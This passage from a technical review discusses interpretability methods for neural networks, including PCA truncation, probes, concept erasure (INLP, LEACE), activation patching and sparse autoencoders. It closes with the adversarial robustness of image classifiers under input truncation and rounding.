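Averaged over all characters, agreement between the simplified and original networks was not clearly lower on Java functions with more deeply nested brackets. Friedman and colleagues suggest this is because the surrounding text in real code often reveals which bracket comes next. For closing brackets alone, agreement was lower on the more deeply nested functions, and the gap grew somewhat when the experimenters assigned bracket types at random and added more types.

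They also used SCAN, a dataset in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a list of commands. Truncation caused no gap on new combinations with the verb "jump", which had appeared only on its own in training. In models that handle this test well, the activation vector for "jump" is close to those for the other verbs, so directions fitted to the other verbs should work for it too. Truncation did cause a small but consistent gap on instructions with longer outputs than any in training.

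### Why the data used for fitting matter

Principal components describe a network's activations on a particular set of inputs, so a direction that hardly varies on those inputs may determine the classification of others.

Suppose the activations vary along two directions, with coordinates a and b, and the network chooses between two answers by the sign of the margin a + 3b. In each set of inputs below, a and b are independent, and each is positive half the time.

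| Inputs | a | b | Direction with the most variance | Agreement if only a is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | ±2 | ±0.1 | a (99.75%) | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, set 1 | ±0.5 | ±1 | b (80%) | 50% |
| Unfamiliar, set 2 | ±2 | ±1 | a (80%) | 50% |

Dropping b never changes the answer on the familiar inputs, because b moves the margin by only 0.3 there. On both unfamiliar sets, b moves the margin by 3 and determines every answer, so the truncated network gives the same answer as the original only half the time.

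Refitting the component on set 1 solves the problem there, because b now has the most variance. Refitting on set 2 doesn't help, because a still has more. Fitting on mixed data can also fail. In an equal mixture of familiar inputs and set 1, a has a variance of 2.125 and b only 0.505, so PCA still keeps a.

Friedman and colleagues propose two explanations for their gaps. The data used for fitting may lack the relevant variation, or may contain it in a direction with little variance, as the work of Lampinen and colleagues on easy and hard features would suggest. The second explanation fits the long bracket sentences better, because the directions came from sentences of the same kind. Either explanation could account for the gap on the deep sentences.

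*AttSVD* (2026) describes a method that could help with both problems in language models. It computes new directions for each prompt and gives more weight to the key directions that the queries use.

### Larger language models

Friedman and colleagues tested only small models, but engineers use almost the same operation to save memory in large ones. *Eigen Attention* (2024), for example, uses Wikipedia text to fit one set of directions shared by keys and queries.

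A table in *FLRC* (2025) shows how much the choice of text can matter. It covers a method called SVD-LLM, which reduces the weight matrices of Llama-3.2-3B to fewer directions and uses activations on a sample text to choose them. These are the perplexities after making the model 10% smaller:

| Text used for fitting | Tested on Wikipedia text | Tested on general web text |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.81 | 11.33 |
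| Wikipedia text | 14.72 | 48.03 |
| General web text | 38.01 | 29.63 |

The reduced model does better on whichever text the directions were fitted to, so neither text is simply harder for it. The method that *FLRC* proposes shows the same pattern with smaller losses.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on keys and values directly in *OjaKV*. Directions fitted to Wikipedia text failed to capture 3.5% of the vectors' squared length on that text and 25.5% on news articles. Updating the directions on a short stretch of news reduced the 25.5% to 9.7%.

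The task results are harder to interpret because the full method both updates the directions and leaves some tokens' vectors untruncated. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a reasoning model's accuracy fell from 43.3% to zero with fixed directions and to 13.0% with the full method. On four retrieval tasks, leaving those tokens' vectors untruncated raised the average score from 38.9% to 57%, and updating the directions added only three more points. Outdated directions therefore explain only a small part of the damage on the retrieval tasks.

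*Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports much less dependence on the data. In 11 language models, the number of components needed for 90% of the variance in the keys hardly changed between Wikipedia text, web text and books. Two datasets can need the same number of components and still have different ones, but components fitted to any of the three worked about equally well in the paper's method. That method tolerates some error in the components, though, because it uses truncated keys only to pick the most relevant quarter of the tokens and then computes attention to those tokens with the full keys. All three datasets are ordinary English, so the results are weak evidence about code or other languages.

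Fitting on a wider range of text seems to help in practice, though it offers no guarantee. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compares fitting on general web text, on each of seven reasoning tasks separately, and on a mixture of all seven. Fitting on web text gave the lowest accuracy, and fitting on the mixture did almost as well as fitting on each task separately.

Matching the sample text to the test inputs seems to matter less for other kinds of compression, such as rounding or removing weights. *Frequency Matters* (2026) reports that a model compressed in these ways sometimes did better on Spanish questions when the sample text was Chinese than when it was Spanish. These methods use the sample text to decide which weights to remove or how to round them, so they don't discard every direction the model leaves unused on that text.

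A similar problem affects *circuits*, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task when everything else is disabled. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for different versions of the same task in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested each circuit on the other versions. Both circuits worked on both versions in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and names the object in a given box. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object on the list reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object.

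### Measuring agreement

New mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out, leaving accuracy unchanged. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call both kinds of change *flips*. Across six ways of rounding language models, accuracy on seven tasks changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice questions.

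Agreement has a weakness of its own when we compare test sets, because it depends on the margins as well as the damage. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximation for small disturbances:

share of changed answers ≈ ρ · (average size of the shift in the margin) / 2.

Here the margin is between the top two tokens, and ρ is the density of margins near zero. The factor of one half appears because only shifts towards the runner-up can change the answer. If the average shift is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, about 1% of answers change. If ρ is twice as large on unfamiliar inputs, about 2% change, even with the same average shift.

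Lower agreement on unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't by itself show that truncation did more damage there. In the bracket experiment, the attention patterns also moved further from the original on the harder test sets, so narrow margins can't be the whole explanation. The code experiment has no such check. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the same vectors on every test set would be a good control. If noise also lowers agreement more on the unfamiliar inputs, narrower margins explain part of the gap.

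Comparing the models' full probabilities gives more detail than comparing only their top answers, but the choice of measure matters. Felicio compared 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 language models with the originals on five collections of text. The share of changed tokens was close to the *total variation*, which is half the sum of absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, averaged over positions (the median ratio was 1.05). The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence was less suitable for comparing test sets because the same value could correspond to different numbers of changed tokens on different texts.

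Some answers change even when the model is unmodified, because tiny rounding differences can determine the result of a near-tie. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a simple check of rerunning the unmodified model with different batch sizes and counting the answers that change.

To test a truncated network on unfamiliar inputs, an experimenter should fit the components on one kind of input, keep them fixed, and report agreement with the original network separately for each test set. The test sets should also be matched for length, which would have made the bracket results much easier to interpret. If agreement drops on the unfamiliar inputs, fitting a second set of components on other examples of the same kind helps identify the cause. If agreement then recovers, the original fitting data lacked the relevant variation. If it doesn't, the network's answer probably depends on directions that have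 little variance even on the new inputs.

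## What do these tests show that a probe does not?

A probe shows that a classifier can read some property from a layer's activations. A truncation or coarsening test that keeps the original readout shows whether the network's own later layers still work without part of those activations. The two results can differ. For example, a probe can find the ends of phrases quite well from BERT's activations, but deleting the directions the probe relies on doesn't make BERT worse at predicting unmasked words.

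### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a finished network. For a layer with activation vector h, the probe's class probabilities are

softmax(Wh + b),

where training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network alone. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the sixteenth. The later probes also had more activations to work with, but error fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks of the same width, so width can't be the whole explanation.

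Later layers can't contain more information about the class than earlier ones, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layers before it. What improves is the form of the information, which a linear classifier can use more easily. (The new readouts that Harley and colleagues trained on a ResNet-18 were probes of this kind, applied to truncated activations.)

A probe can score well on an untrained network. On MNIST, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good score also doesn't show that the network uses the property being probed. When a network names the animal in a photograph, its activations will usually contain some information about the background, and a probe may recover that information even if the network doesn't use it to name the animal.

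### Random labels as a control

A probe with enough capacity may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

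| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score from memorising words.

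Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words. If so, the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after reporting that its own probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

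The control has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state out of a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat it. However good the control is, though, a selective probe only shows what can be read from the activations.

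### Four possible results

Damaging the activations and then trying both readouts gives more information than a probe on intact activations. There are four possible results:

| Original readout | New readout | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept | Accuracy kept | The later layers didn't need the discarded part on these inputs |
| Accuracy lost | Accuracy kept | The information is present, but in a form the later layers can't use |
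| Accuracy kept | Accuracy lost | The information is present and usable, and the new classifier is too weak or had too few examples |
| Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost | The information is gone, or neither readout can decode it |

The third row is possible because the original readout is often more powerful than the new one. For an early layer, the original readout consists of most of the network, while the new readout may be a single linear classifier.

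Redundancy can keep accuracy high even when a test removes information the network uses. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the network answers according to the sign of their sum. Setting either unit alone to zero changes no answers, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. PCA avoids this mistake because two identical units vary along a single component, so truncation keeps or removes both. It doesn't help with copies at other token positions or in a part of the network that bypasses the damage. Qwen3-32B, for example, could rebuild flipped signs from the earlier text.

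Accuracy can also drop because the altered activations are unlike any the later layers received in training. The clearest case is massive activations, where setting them to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B but setting them to their mean had no effect. PCA truncation sets the discarded coordinates to their mean, which is safer, but the resulting combination of coordinates can still be abnormal. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, (cos t, sin t), replacing the second coordinate with its mean gives (cos t, 0), which is inside the circle for almost every t. Another option is to take the discarded coordinates from a different input. If the result depends strongly on the choice of replacement, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the replacement.

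### Deleting one property

To test whether a network uses a particular property, such as part of speech, researchers delete the directions that predict that property, regardless of how much variance they have. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the property, removes the direction or directions the probe uses, and repeats on what is left until no probe beats guessing the most common label.

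Two units are enough to show how this works. Let z be the property and n something unrelated, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activations be h = (z + n, n). The best linear probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives exactly z. Its direction is w = (1, −1)/√2, and removing it,

ĥ = h − (w · h) w,

replaces both entries with their average, z/2 + n. The average still depends on z, so a new probe with its boundary at 1 gets z right in three cases out of four. A second round of INLP removes the only remaining direction, and n disappears along with z.

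INLP works poorly here because the best direction for reading z differs from the direction in which z moves the activations. The mean of h is (1, 0) when z is +1 and (−1, 0) when z is −1, so z moves the activations along (1, 0). Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, for the usual convex losses, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output over a class depends only on the class mean, so its average output is then the same for every class. With a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average output, so a constant guess of that output does at least as well.

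It is therefore enough to make the class means equal. The simplest way is to remove the direction δ that joins them. Their method, LEACE, does it with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

ĥ = h − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀC⁻¹δ],

where C is the covariance matrix and μ the overall mean. In the example δ = (2, 0), μ = 0, and C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The formula subtracts (z, 0) and leaves (n, n).

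| Operation | Result | Mean squared change | z read correctly | n read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z + n, n) | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the top PC | 0.85z + 1.38n along it | 0.38 | 75% | 100% |
| INLP, one round | (z/2 + n, z/2 + n) | 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Remove δ | (0, n) | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Truncation changes the vectors least, but it happens to damage z without removing it, so it wouldn't be a clean test of either property.

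Real activations show the same contrast between one well-chosen direction and many. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed gender from word vectors with a single projection based on the class means. The projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of random words.

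Equal means don't guarantee that the information is gone. If one class has activations of −1 and +1 equally often and the other always has 0, the means are equal, but a nonlinear layer can still separate the classes perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a linear score can rank members of the two classes better than chance after such an erasure. A network that works normally after LEACE may therefore still be using the property.

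### What BERT loses when a property goes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to delete grammatical properties from BERT's last-layer activations, then passed the edited activations to BERT's own word-prediction layer. They compared each deletion with removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
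|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that the prediction layer depends on the deleted directions. For grammatical roles, deleting random directions does nearly as much damage as deleting the targeted ones, and in the later experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues it did slightly more.

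Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that a probe can detect but the network doesn't need, though the result depends on the inputs. In this test, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% when they removed random directions instead. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, but this is weak evidence because it covers only six properties.

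Another check gave BERT the deleted property back as an extra input and fine-tuned the prediction layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so deleting grammatical role must have destroyed other information too. The successful recoveries are weaker evidence that only the intended property was deleted, because fine-tuning can improve predictions even when nothing is missing.

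Belrose and colleagues reran the part-of-speech test on BERT with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat guessing, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of method also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers.

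They then applied LEACE to the input of every layer in several larger language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, which also makes part of speech unreadable to linear classifiers, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods delete the same linear information, so the older method's extra loss must come from damage to other information. LEACE does less of this damage but probably still does some, since words with different parts of speech also differ in meaning and frequency.

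A network's classifications can depend on a property in one layer and not in the next few. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, gave LLaMA-7B examples of random strings labelled 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. They found the directions that encode string length with a variant of PCA that uses the labels, and deleted them from the activations at the examples' answers. This lowered accuracy when done in early layers, but hardly at all when done in the middle ones. By the middle layers, the model had probably turned the lengths into something closer to "short" and "long".

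### Probing and removing the same units

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probing units with removing them in four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by how much more strongly a unit responds to the class than to others and by how active it is overall. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

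The probes did best on units that respond much more strongly to the class than to others, and on units that respond much more weakly to it. Removing the group of units that was both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG-16, few other groups mattered much, while in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2 several did. The damage also varied widely between classes. Removing one group in AlexNet lowered the class "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but no group lowered "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60.

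Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes only partly identify the important units. Their measure of damage probably exaggerates the mismatch. They counted lost places only on images of the class itself, and a ReLU unit that responds weakly to a class is often already near zero on those images, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. Such a unit might still matter by preventing the network from giving that label to other images, which this measure would miss. A unit's overall activity also affects the measured damage, because zeroing a large activation moves the activation vector further. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would be a fairer test of whether its variation matters.

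The size of the activations matters in language models too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and split its weight vector into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Removing the features best aligned with the probe didn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. They identified substantially more of the features whose removal did change it when they also considered how the features activate, as the rule of variance times sensitivity would suggest.

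### Copying activations from another input

*Activation patching* replaces activations with those from a run on a different input, instead of deleting them, to see whether the answer changes to match. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tried it on a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. They ran the model on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape erased, then copied the remaining shape's middle-layer activations from the first run into the second. The answer changed from one to two, although a probe could barely predict the count from such activations. In the final layers the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying that shape's activations there had no effect.

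The weak probes in the middle layers may partly reflect a lack of data. Each probe had to fit weights for 768 activations using about 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images. The final-layer result is harder to explain this way. The pattern was different again for the token from which the network reads its answer. A probe could read the count from it in the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing information from the rest of the image to that token, which would be another case of redundancy.

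A probe that succeeds at every layer is little help in finding where a computation happens. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a case in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, where a probe separated spatial questions from logical ones at every layer. Even a probe restricted to a single direction worked across a wide range of early layers, but changing the activations along that direction had by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

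### Patching an unused pathway

Patching can also mislead, especially when it replaces only one direction of the activation vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units that returns its input x. The hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third transmits x to the output.

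If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output for x = 5, although the third unit, which normally determines the output alone, still has its value from x = 1. The difference in the first unit between the two runs has moved the second unit away from zero, so the second unit now affects the output, which it never does on real inputs.

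Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model keeps track of which name came first, and one feed-forward block played almost no part in this. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used optimisation to find a direction in that block, and patching along it made the model favour the wrong name.

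| What they copied | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

It is suspicious that one direction has a larger effect than the whole block that contains it. The block has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations can't affect the outputs. Many directions could therefore be like the first unit in the small network.

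Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations normally vary partly in directions the next layer ignores, so even a good direction can fail the test in the table's third row. In the small network, they calculate that the third unit keeps only 20% of its effect once they remove the part that can't reach the output. But they didn't rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With the rescaling, the hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction passes too, because only one direction in this network can affect the output at all, and both reduce to it. The small network therefore can't settle whether the test works. (Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is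 artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions trade places.)

Wu and colleagues have a better argument about GPT-2. The patch changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they take as a failure to find anything, and they point out that a large percentage reduction in the lead can be trivial if the lead was tiny to begin with. But the lead here averaged about 3.5, so the patch removed about 1.6, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such contributions would reliably change the answer. The two groups agree that the residual stream contains the name-order information and that the feed-forward block doesn't contribute it. They disagree mainly about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates counts as part of how the model works. It shouldn't count when the question is what the model's ordinary answers depend on.

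PCA truncation avoids this problem, at least on the data used to fit the components. A direction in which the activations never vary is at right angles to every component with any variance, so removing those components doesn't change the activations along it. Binarisation and rounding can cause the problem because they change each unit separately, which can alter a combination of units that is constant on real inputs.

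### Sparse autoencoders and principal components

PCA describes every activation vector with the same few directions, while a sparse autoencoder uses a different handful of its many features for each token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares how much variance each method leaves unexplained when using 64 numbers per token plus the first principal component.

| Model | Next 64 components | Best 64 components for each token | Sparse autoencoder |
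|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

Letting PCA choose its components for each token closes some of the gap, but not most of it. *SplInterp* (2025) offers a partial explanation by placing sparse autoencoders between two simpler methods: replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster, and running a separate PCA within each cluster. In a small test on points in a plane, the autoencoder's error was between theirs. Some of its advantage over ordinary PCA may therefore come from treating different regions of the activation space differently.

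Better reconstruction isn't evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov built artificial data from known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which the feature directions or activation patterns were random. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

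A sparse autoencoder's features also depend on its random initialization. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. PCA gives the same components every time on the same data, unless two eigenvalues are equal, but that doesn't make them more meaningful. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the tenth principal component mixed two properties of the detector signal that the autoencoder separated. In the same paper, a linear probe was good at predicting large errors in a neutrino's estimated direction, although no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for this.

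An informal test on film reviews shows how easily an experimenter can truncate activations by accident. The experimenter trained classifiers to separate positive reviews from negative ones, using either the original activations of two small Pythia language models or the features from ready-made autoencoders for those models. The classifiers consistently did worse on the autoencoder features, which made the features look bad for classification. A reader who ran the code noticed that accuracy in the early layers was low even on the training reviews, which is odd for a classifier with thousands of features and only about 1,000 examples. In one early layer, only two features were active on any of these reviews.

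The early layer's encoding had reduced every review to two numbers, and those two features had been trained to reconstruct general text, not to describe film reviews. The fair comparison for that layer would have been with the top two principal components of the original activations. The autoencoders for the last layers had hundreds of active features and still did somewhat worse than the original activations, so part of the negative result remains.

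## Does discarding components or precision make a network harder to fool?

Discarding components or precision can force an attacker to change an input more, but much of the protection that early studies reported disappeared once the attacker took the defence into account. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change is often too small to see. PCA truncation should remove such changes if they lie mostly along directions with little variance, and quantisation should remove them if they are smaller than the rounding step.

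### Random changes and chosen ones

A network can keep its accuracy under truncation, rounding or noise and still be easy to fool, because an attacker chooses the direction of the change. Let g be the gradient of a margin, which lists the margin's slope along each number in the input. A small change δ moves the margin by about g · δ. Among all changes of length ε, the one pointing straight against g does the most harm and lowers the margin by ε‖g‖. A random change of the same length moves it by ε‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the change and g. The squared cosines between any vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction cos² θ averages 1/d. The margin then typically moves by only

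ε‖g‖ / √d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Random noise therefore has to be about 55 times as long as the most effective change to move the margin equally far.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, tested random noise and optimised changes on a convolutional network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They let each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. The network classified 91% of the images correctly with random noise, but only 1% with changes optimised by *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient. The noise was uniform between the limits, which makes it up to 42% shorter than an optimised change can be, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap in accuracy.

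Truncation and rounding errors aren't purely random, but nobody chooses them to change a particular answer, so they usually affect a margin much less than the worst change of the same length would.

### Truncating the input

The case for PCA as a defence rests on the slopes. Removing a component changes a margin by an amount that depends on variance times squared slope, λⱼgⱼ², but an attacker can move the input along any direction, however little it normally varies. Only the slopes limit the damage, which is at most

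ε √(Σⱼ gⱼ²).

Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a slope of 1, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a slope of 10. Both contribute equally to the margin on ordinary inputs, but an attacker gets ten times as much effect per unit of change from the second. Discarding the second component reduces the most that a change of length ε can move the margin from about 10ε to ε.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, expected classifiers to have many such components, because a component with little variance needs a large weight to influence the answer. A linear support vector machine trained on MNIST digits mostly followed this pattern. The main exception was the first component, which separates the class means well and had the largest weight. They then projected the inputs onto the top components, trained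 new classifiers on these projections, and attacked them with full knowledge of the defence. The last column shows how much longer the change had to be to fool the classifier on 60% of the inputs.

| Data and classifier | Components kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Increase in the change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 80 of 784 | 91.5% | 90.6% | 6 times |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 40 of 784 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.7 times |
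| Phone motion sensors, linear | 70 of 561 | 96.7% | 94.4% | 1.5 times |

Truncation looked like a much better defence when the attacker didn't know about it. Changes of length 0.5 fooled the undefended linear classifier on 99% of the digits. When the classifier was truncated to 80 components, changes designed for the undefended version fooled it on 2% of the digits, and changes designed for the truncated version fooled it on about 20%.

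Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The network with 25 components was the hardest of these to fool and needed changes nearly three times as large as the one with all 784. But an ordinary, undefended convolutional network was more accurate and even harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner also projected the digits onto the top components, turned the result back into images, and trained a convolutional network on those, but it was no harder to fool than one trained on the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found only a marginal gain for a convolutional network.

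Carlini and Wagner also tested the assumption that harmful changes lie in the low-variance directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported that adversarial examples have unusually large coordinates along the last components. This is true on MNIST, but the cause is the blank border around the digits. Border pixels are almost always zero, so the last 74 components hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, and nearly any change to the border shows up there. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. They could also fool networks with changes confined to the top components.

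The gain for fully connected networks does seem real. Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, used the top components as a fixed first layer, again with an attacker who knew about it. These networks resisted attacks better than networks with a random projection of the same size, so having fewer inputs can't be the whole explanation. They also did better than networks that learned their own projection. Resistance was best at an intermediate number of components, which would make sense if keeping too few discards information needed to identify the class and keeping too many restores the steep directions. All the networks were fully connected and classified either digits or small pictures of clothing, so the results don't resolve the objection about convolutional networks.

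### Rounding the pixels

*Feature squeezing* reduces the number of colour levels in the input image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, scaled each colour value to between 0 and 1, rounded it to fewer bits and left the network unchanged. They tested this on adversarial images from nine to eleven kinds of attack, depending on the dataset. All the attacks targeted the network without rounding.

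| Dataset | Bits per colour value | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 99.4% | 13.0% |
| MNIST | 1 | 99.3% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 94.8% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 93.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 68.0% | 52.1% |

Xu and colleagues don't recommend rounding as a defence by itself, because an attacker who knows about it can exploit the thresholds. For example, pixels of 0.49 and 0.51 look like the same grey, but one-bit rounding turns the first black and the second white. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the network's answers with and without rounding (or blurring) and rejecting images where the two differ too much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an attack that took one-bit rounding into account succeeded on every MNIST image tried, although the average length of the change rose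 from 1.38 to 3.86.

A short calculation shows why rounding helps on MNIST and can do harm elsewhere. Suppose the values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, which are a step s apart, and an attacker shifts each value by a smaller amount δ. A share δ/s of the values cross a threshold and jump by a full step, while the rest don't move. The mean squared change after rounding is

(δ/s) · s² = δs,

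compared with δ² before. With a step of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, rounding removes the change from 90% of the values but makes the mean squared change ten times larger. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, far from the one-bit threshold of 0.5, so there rounding removes small changes from nearly all of them.

### Rounding the activations

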